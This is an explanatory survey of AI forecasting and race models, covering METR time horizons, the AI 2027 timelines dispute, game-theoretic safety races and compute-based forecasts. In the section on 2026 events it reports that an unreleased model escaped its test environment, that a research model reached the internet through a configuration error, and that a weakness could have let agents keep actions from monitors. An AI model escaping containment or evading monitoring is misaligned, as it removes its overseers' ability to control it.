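Logistic curves fitted to OpenAI's figures put the 50 per cent time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months, which is not much longer than in METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80 per cent time horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Both 80 per cent figures are very rough, since they lie far below the task lengths in the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. The two time horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's own tasks, but a forecaster who needs reliable AI workers can't assume that they will in real research.

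METR has begun to test less tidy work, and in November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the coding trend to all of AI research assumes that AI systems' judgement will catch up with their coding.

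### Constant or shrinking doubling times

Suppose that the time horizon is 16 hours and the doubling time is four months. Seven doublings lead to 2,048 hours, about one working year, and take 28 months. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total for n doublings is then

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

where T is the first doubling time and a is the reduction. With T at 4 months and a at 0.1, seven doublings take about 21 months. Fourteen doublings lead to roughly 131 working years, close to the level that Lifland later thought an automated coder would need. They take 56 months at a constant rate but only 31 on the accelerating curve. That curve reaches infinity at T/a, or 40 months.

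The total time depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Fourteen doublings take 41 months if each is 5 per cent shorter, and 24 months if each is 15 per cent shorter.

It would be hard to tell from the data which curve is right. After a year, the constant rate gives a time horizon of 128 hours and the 10 per cent reduction gives 167. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, which is too wide to separate two values that differ by less than a third. The forecast will have come true or failed by the time the curves are far apart.

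METR extrapolates exponential growth because it fitted data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe the past simply, but they provide little evidence about time horizons of months or years.

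*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by thezvi, separates two reasons forecasters give for expecting acceleration. One is the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The other is that doubling the length of tasks AI can complete may get easier as the tasks get longer. Someone who can carry out a one-year project has learned most of what a two-year project requires, whereas going from one hour to two may require new skills.

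If an AI has a constant 1 per cent chance per hour of making an error it can't repair, its time horizon (the length of task it can complete half the time) is about 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles this to about 138 hours. The argument that doublings get easier for long tasks therefore requires each halving of the error rate to take less effort than the last, for instance because the AI gets better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes. The time horizon becomes infinite only if the AI stops making errors it can't repair.

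There is now some evidence for the feedback loop. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The result depends partly on unreleased systems, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that without them, one could still argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump. Even a pace that has nearly doubled once could stay at its new level, so the finding doesn't favour a curve that accelerates without end.

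### The AI 2027 timelines model

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters behind the timelines model for *AI 2027*, wanted to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In the simpler of their two methods, they started with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years. They gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to a constant doubling time, and about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. They then sped up both curves to allow for AI's help with research.

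In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the time horizon reaches infinity after 45 months, even without any speed-up from AI research. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number. titotal objected that the forecasters had treated the 10 per cent as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model, and had justified the accelerating curve badly. One of their arguments was that developers now release systems sooner after training them. But if older systems had waited longer for release, progress between systems was slower than their release dates suggest, which is evidence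 against acceleration.

Lifland withdrew that argument and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. He still found acceleration plausible, because extending the time horizon from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than extending it from one day to ten. An updated version of the model, already on the project's website when the critique appeared, treated the reduction as uncertain and let the acceleration begin at longer time horizons. It gave about a 90 per cent chance that acceleration would begin eventually, and titotal thought this no better justified than the original.

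A reader of the forecast changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder. Under the forecast's formula, going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work (about 250 hours) takes ten doublings and 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years at a constant rate, but the total stays under 45 months because the curve accelerates. The model's output therefore barely depends on how capable AI is today, which is what METR measures.

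thezvi agreed that the experiment exposed a fault, but argued that acceleration should begin only once AI can do tasks of at least several minutes, so nobody would use the model with such a low starting value. This is a fair defence of the forecast for 2025. It also means that the modeller has to decide when the acceleration starts, and the past trend can't supply that date.

When titotal ran the model's speed-up from AI research backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent. The speed-up also meant that even the curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. Lifland agreed to correct the description. He had not yet looked closely at the backward calculation, but found the forward speed-up intuitively reasonable.

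The forecasters preferred their other method. It estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR, then extends the time horizon from that date and adds guesses for the remaining obstacles. The write-up described a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first called this a falsehood, but apologised after finding the chosen ranges in a table in the write-up.

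Lifland said the fitted curve had informed the chosen dates. He defended using judgement to adjust a fit, but agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear and that the RE-Bench step should perhaps be removed. Lifland seems to have the better argument about the fit itself. When titotal fitted the highest achievable score by computer, the result was about 0.5, although known solutions already scored 1.0.

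A widely shared graph had a similar problem. Its caption said each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent, and neither method produced the curve. Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that it didn't represent them, and promised to fix the graph.

titotal drew six curves that someone could defend using METR's data if they were allowed to explain away some of the points. The curves differ widely in when they reach the time horizons the two forecasters require.

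| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's level | Reaches Lifland's level |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 per cent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth rate rises slowly, without reaching infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
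| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them and did not think them equally likely. Fitting three parameters to the 11 available points was enough to produce either an infinite time horizon by 2030 or one of a few months. Lifland replied that titotal's slowly rising curve seemed less plausible than the project's own. He also thought that a forecaster should include important factors even when there are no data on them, whereas titotal wanted evidence for each one.

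Both positions are reasonable, but Lifland's requires wide ranges, whereas the original model used fixed values for the size of the reduction and the starting value. Lifland's update moved the medians of the two methods to 2029 and 2030, but still gave a chance of about 25 to 40 per cent that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028. The AI Futures Model, which replaced this one in December 2025, kept the possibility that doublings get easier.

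### How the predictions have turned out

Two assessments from November 2026 disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. thezvi compares the scenario with METR's estimate that research at Anthropic is going about twice as fast, and puts actual progress several months ahead. Naam compares the scenario's time horizons with the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete in practice, and finds actual progress well behind and falling further back.

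Both could be right, since they measure different quantities at different companies. AI could double the speed of research by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI largely as an assistant. In that case, the scenario would be roughly right about the pace but wrong about the mechanism, because it has AI agents taking over long projects. However, METR's estimate relies on evidence that Anthropic partly removed from the public report, and OpenAI's figures depend on how OpenAI estimates each task's length.

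Neither assessment directly tests the timelines model. The scenario describes a single path, in which the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027, and none of its authors had 2027 as their median date when titotal wrote. A model that gives this path a modest probability isn't wrong just because events go more slowly. The two fastest curves in titotal's table are easier to judge, because they put a superhuman coder in 2026, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of two to four hours. One of those curves used Jurkovic's median settings, so those settings, at least in combination, gave too early a date.

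The measured speed-up at Anthropic is also evidence about only one of the model's two sources of acceleration, the feedback loop. It doesn't show that task length gets easier to extend as tasks get longer, the assumption titotal criticised most strongly.

The arrival date of the superhuman coder will not settle that dispute either. Suppose that a model with easier doublings gives a 30 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and a model without them gives 15 per cent, roughly in line with what Lifland said about the updated version. Someone who considers the two models equally likely should raise the probability of the model with easier doublings to 67 per cent if the superhuman coder arrives by then, and lower it only to 45 per cent if it doesn't. Timing several doublings at task lengths of weeks and months would be a better test, but METR would first need many more tasks that long,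 and people willing to spend months completing them.

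## Representing competing developers as one actor or as identical rivals

The AI Futures Model, Kwa's equations and extrapolated time horizons all treat AI research as the work of one developer, or of a field that behaves like one. Real developers watch one another, and each may decide how much safety work to do by guessing what the others will do. To study such decisions, modellers usually replace the single developer with several similar ones, which adds rivalry to the model but also requires assumptions about how rivals decide.

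### What a merger hides

Treating developers as one actor saves a lot of work, because the modeller needs only one set of inputs and no theory of how companies respond to each other. This is reasonable for predicting dates if the modeller fits the model to the leading company's record, which already reflects the pressure from rivals. The forecast then assumes that this pressure will stay about the same.

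Treating developers as one actor causes larger errors when a model pools the whole field's resources. With exponents near the middle of Kwa's ranges (0.225 for labour and 0.675 for computing power), a developer with a fifth of the field's staff and chips produces about 23 per cent as much research as a single developer with all of them. If five such companies all made the same discoveries in secret, the field would advance at 23 per cent of the merged rate. If they made entirely different discoveries and shared them at once, it would advance at 117 per cent. The actual rate is somewhere in between, since developers keep secrets but also hire each other's staff.

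A one-developer model also leaves out racing, though it can sometimes bound what rivals will do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop AI until they stop for good. The further the leader goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm gains from continuing as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leader stops no earlier than a firm whose rival never started, and no later than a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop.

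Suppose that a year of development raises profits by 20 per cent for a firm whose rival never started and by 25 per cent for two firms that are level, and that each year adds five percentage points to the annual risk of disaster. The lower and upper limits are then four and five years, so the one-firm model is nearly right. But the upper limit holds only if each firm learns quickly enough that the other has stopped. Otherwise, there are equilibria (sets of strategies from which no firm gains by changing its strategy alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

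### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed a race model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, and the other teams' safety levels don't affect those odds.

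A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking fewer precautions. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

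Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

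s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. The second team can overtake only by being even less safe than the leader, so the leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the second team. This happens when the leader's safety, s, equals its lead divided by e. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

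| Teams | Hostility | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Hostility between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams nearly always does. The exception is when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

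The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because seeing a rival close behind gives a leader a particular reason to take risks.

Nobody has measured μ or e, so these percentages are not estimates of real risk. The model is more useful for finding the direction of an effect. For example, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses it to assess a promise by developers to share extreme profits. If such a promise halved hostility from 0.8 to 0.4 among five uninformed teams, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.09 to 0.34, because disaster would be less likely and losing would be less bad.

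### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams differ in capability, but they all draw their capabilities from the same range and feel the same hostility. The averages in the table don't show how much the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. When every capability is public and hostility is 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, while one ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.125.

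*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the gap between two states one of its main variables, because the leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength while the one behind is tempted to cut corners. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves the gap out. Its formula defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so pausing alone always lowers security, whether the state is a month ahead or five years ahead. The formula also has no term for accidents, which the paper justifies by arguing that an opponent's superiority is an immediate danger and a misaligned AI is a later one. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore follows largely from how it defines security.

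A model with identical rivals also can't help a government decide which developer to support. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. A modeller who gives every developer the same attitude to safety would miss this condition.

The number of rivals can reverse the effect of a policy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each firm expects to gain from AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always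 brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, offers a similar explanation for why the United States and China are investing faster despite acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic.

### When companies spend safety on speed

The research group Modeling Cooperation built a web app around a 2022 model of AI competition by Robert Trager and colleagues. It starts with the question of why AI systems might be just as dangerous a few years after researchers find a cheap way to make them safer and every company adopts it.

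In the model, a company can get more performance from its AI by accepting more risk. A safety improvement lowers the risk at every level of performance, so a company may respond by pushing performance higher, especially under pressure from rivals. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts, for instance, may drive a little faster, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit.

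A hypothetical company raises its performance until its risk of disaster reaches 20 per cent or it hits the limit of current technology, a performance of 150. Risk rises in proportion to performance and is initially 20 per cent at a performance of 100. If a safety improvement cuts the risk at any given performance by a fifth, the company raises its performance to 125 and the risk returns to 20 per cent. If the cut is a third, the company reaches the limit of 150, still with a 20 per cent risk. Only larger cuts make the company safer. If the cut is a half, the company stops at 150 with a 15 per cent risk.

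A reckless company would have been at 150 from the start, with a risk of 30 per cent. Since it can't go any faster, every improvement makes it safer. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, and that small improvements may achieve little when companies are already fairly careful.

In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula would have to determine who wins. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies develop technology that raises the performance limit, which would weaken the model's optimistic case.

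The choice of formula affects ordinary risk compensation too. If a discovery halved the number of points a team loses for a given level of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. Five uninformed teams with a hostility of 0.8 would raise their safety from 0.25 to 0.5 and give up exactly as many points as before, so the discovery's full safety benefit would remain. Both models have competing developers who trade safety for speed, but they lead to different conclusions about whether safety research works. To settle this, someone would have to measure how much a small gain in performance improves a company's chance of winning.

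### Races with more than one move

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, including stopping and restarting. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

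Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both develop at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. If racing ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by keeping pace with it once that risk exceeds 5 per cent a year. They may still race when the risk is somewhat above 5 per cent if each expects the other to.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the two models concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms see whether a rival is still holding back and can respond. A model with only one move can't include this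 second kind of information, so it can't show any benefit from monitoring.

Most race models also leave out what determines the speed of progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines a growth model with a game in which two parties to a pause agreement are each tempted to advance in secret. To keep the combined model manageable, the paper solves the game for one review date at a time and assumes the length of the leader's window of opportunity.

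### Simulated populations

Agent-based models replace perfectly rational players with many simulated ones that follow simple rules. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy more successful strategies. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers are s times as fast but have a probability p of a setback that destroys their gains.

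When the final prize far outweighs any earnings along the way, two thresholds determine the result:

developers as a group do better if all are safe: p > 1 − 1/s

safe strategies spread: p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, regulation lowers their average payoff. At a risk of 60 per cent, unsafe developers take over in short races and safe ones in long races, where earnings during the race count for more.

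These payoffs count only gains and losses to the developers. Extending the setback to the other developers leaves the thresholds unchanged, but counting harm to people outside the race would presumably justify regulation at lower levels of risk.

The simulation adds a plausible way for bad habits to spread without anybody calculating an equilibrium. But the modeller must choose which strategies exist, how strongly developers imitate success and how often they experiment. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also varies the structure of the population. All these choices are hard to check, because there are only a few leading AI developers and they have not run hundreds of races to learn from.

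Researchers can at least check whether people behave like the simulated players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar race online. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they looked at players who were level in the race and had played safely. These players' odds of choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

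This supports simulations in which developers copy their opponents, although the analysis doesn't prove cause and effect, and people playing for small sums may behave differently from the heads of large companies. Language models would cost less than human players, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do in the same game.

### Feedback between companies and governments

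System dynamics is a method for simulating quantities that feed back on one another, such as AI capability, public anger and regulation. It lets a modeller ask whether governments could slow or pause AI development in time, which the race models above can't do because they contain no government. A small example has two equations:

yearly growth of capability = a × (capability − regulation)

yearly growth of regulation = b × (capability − regulation)

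Some modellers of AI governance put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, where a capability of 1 means AGI. Suppose capability starts at 0.3 and regulation at 0.2, and capability grows at a yearly rate of 0.5 times the gap between them. If regulation grows at 0.4 times the gap, it never catches up, and capability reaches 1 in under nine years. If regulation grows at 0.6 times the gap, the gap closes and capability levels off at 0.8. The outcome therefore depends on whether governments respond to the gap faster than it drives development.

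The common scale makes it easy to connect very different things, but it also makes the model hard to check. Nobody can measure whether regulation stands at 0.2 or 0.3, or show that a gap of 0.1 means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Modellers also often revise such a model when its output looks implausible. Revising it can expose gaps in their thinking, but the output can't then count as independent support for their views.

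Smooth equations also turn sudden events into rates. If serious accidents happen once every five years on average, the model adds a fifth of an accident each year, and regulation rises steadily. But if real accidents occur independently at that rate, there is a 37 per cent chance of none in the first five years. A government that acts only after an accident would then do nothing during that time, a possibility the average path does not show.

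### People playing the parts

In the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising, people play the governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Usually, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams decide how to divide their AI research and choose up to two policy actions of any kind, which they may keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

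Players can take actions that no equation includes. In the games, espionage was common, and so was deception about agreements to slow down. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and the losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Governments usually reacted slowly. Cooperation was hard to achieve, and a government generally had to impose it.

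It is hard to know how much of this reflects the world and how much reflects the game. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They also differed in how they judged whether an advanced AI was safe, which is the quantity that Armstrong and colleagues reduce to s. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to. The facilitators acknowledge most of these problems. The exercise is better suited to finding moves that a formal model has left out than to estimating how often they would happen.

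### Race models and the events of 2026

Several developers slowed down in 2026, which allows a rough check of the race models. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic stated in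 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These events fit poorly with the assumption that developers play a one-shot game. Developers stopped, fixed problems and started again, as they can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but not in *Racing to the Precipice*. They also paused without waiting for an agreement, which is hard to explain if pausing alone always makes a developer worse off.

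But the pauses set OpenAI back very little. If capability doubles every four months, losing 11 days leaves a developer's capability only about 6 per cent lower than it would have been, too small a difference to matter even to forecasts that assume unimpeded progress. OpenAI was also responding to failures of its own systems, and could expect much of the blame for them. In Han and colleagues' model, developers likewise bear the losses from their own setbacks. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would give up a lead to reduce a danger that it shares with everyone else.

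Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the central assumption of race models, that a developer's caution depends on its rivals. It fits best with models that include the gap between leader and laggard. A model of identical rivals who are always level could not represent the policy.

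The assumption that developers don't communicate looks weak. In January, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, indicated they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce it. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. ANI reported that Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI promised to match this.

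Such statements would change nothing if every company preferred to race whatever the others did. They could matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and restraint are possible and the outcome depends on expectations. Evaluators could matter more, because they can shorten the delay before rivals learn that somebody has broken a promise. But Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that an evaluator who reveals that a rival is close behind may tempt the leader to take more risks. If both models are roughly right, evaluators should publish whether a developer is keeping its commitments and be more careful about publishing details of its capabilities.

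Outside access does not yet provide full verification. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let AI agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

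Most race models leave out government. That is easier to defend for these events, since the companies presented the pauses as their own decisions. It is a poor assumption for what might come next, because a model without a government can't be used to assess either the case for intervention or the objections to it. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier development, while critics warned that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

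OpenAI's pauses were short, and both followed incidents involving its own systems. A long pause by a developer with a narrow lead and no recent accident would be much stronger evidence against the pessimistic models.

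## Factors set from outside the model or left out

A modeller can put a factor inside the model, where other parts of the model can change it. The modeller can also feed it in as an exogenous input that follows a fixed path, or leave it out, as race modellers do with government.

One forecaster might make a developer's spending on chips depend on its revenue, and its revenue on how capable its AI is. Another might assume that spending doubles every year whatever happens. A third might extend a trend in capability and leave spending out.

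These choices give different results when something disrupts the plan. Suppose a shortage leaves a developer with 2 per cent fewer chips than planned. If spending follows a fixed path, the loss stays at 2 per cent. But weaker AI may also earn less revenue. If every one per cent of lost computing power takes another 0.5 per cent off the chip budget, the first loss leads to a further 1 per cent, then 0.5 per cent, and so on, and the total approaches 4 per cent. In general,

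total loss = first loss / (1 − g)

where g is the strength of the feedback, here 0.5. If g could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the total could be anywhere between 2.5 and 10 per cent. The fixed path is too optimistic if there is any feedback at all, but the fuller model needs a number that perhaps nobody has measured.

### From biological anchors to GATE

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the method treats computing power as the key bottleneck, so the problem becomes when a developer could afford enough of it. Cotra used biology to guess how much is enough. Several of the guesses, or anchors, start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in the length of the tasks the AI must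 learn to plan. The most demanding anchor is the total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average.

The rest of the model consists of three fixed paths. A dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years, and algorithms become twice as efficient at about the same rate. Spending on the largest training run climbs to about $200 billion and then grows by 3 per cent a year. Because these paths are fixed, an AI that did half the work of designing chips would not make computing power get cheaper any faster. The model's median date was about 2050.

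Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement and put the research process inside the model. At each step, the model multiplies software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. That figure determines what share of tasks AI can do. That share determines how much AI speeds up research on software and chips, and how much it adds to economic output, which pays for more computing power at the next step.

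Davidson's best guess was that AI could do 20 per cent of mental work (weighted by its economic value in 2020) after a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of it after a run of 10^36. In the model, crossing this ten-thousandfold gap takes about 12 years with growing human investment alone and about five with AI's help.

Investment is set partly from outside Davidson's model. Once AI can do 6 per cent of the work, investors "wake up", and spending switches to faster growth rates that Davidson chose in advance. Annual growth in staff and equipment for chip research, for instance, rises from about 4 per cent to 17 per cent. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky", because the model contains no reasons for anyone to invest. The model also leaves out training data and the delay between developing an AI and using it.

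*GATE* (2025), an interactive model from Epoch AI, calculates how much to invest rather than taking investment as an input. It includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand quickly. Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing the paper, thought it did better than earlier models at representing how automation earns money that then pays for more chip factories. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median parameters put AGI in 2034.

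| Factor | Cotra | Davidson | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed | Estimated from biology | Estimated from biology | Estimated from biology |
| Algorithmic progress | Fixed path | Modelled | Modelled |
| AI's help with research | Omitted | Modelled | Modelled |
| Investment | Fixed path | Preset rates that rise after a trigger | Modelled |
| Approximate date | 2050 | 2040 | 2034 |

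A factor that has no effect in one model can matter in a model with a wider boundary. Suppose the requirement for full automation stays the same, but AI can do the first 20 per cent of the work with much less computing power than Davidson assumed. AGI then arrives sooner in Davidson's model, because AI starts helping with research earlier. The date doesn't change in Cotra's model, where partial automation has no effect.

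The dates in the table don't show how much each widening contributed, because the inputs changed too. Davidson made a cleaner comparison by giving both models the same range of requirements, and the median year for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043. AI's help with research accounts for only part of those ten years, because Davidson also let developers spend more and let AI systems make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. In a comparison of single best-guess runs, Davidson attributed about six years to AI's help and two to faster growth in spending.

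Davidson also ran the model with a range of requirements whose median was 100,000 times lower. This moved the date from 2043 to late 2033, about as far as switching models had moved it.

### Did the errors come from structure or inputs?

By 2026, many forecasters thought that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, attributes most of the error to the growth of effective compute, which Cotra and Davidson had expected to be about 3.6-fold a year but was 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by 30 per cent a year, and it grew by about 200 per cent.

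The biggest training runs of 2020 would have had to be about a trillion times larger to meet a typical requirement in Cotra's range. With constant growth, the wait would be roughly as follows:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

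Cotra's actual date was later than the first row implies because spending slows in the later years of the forecast. Still, correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all the error.

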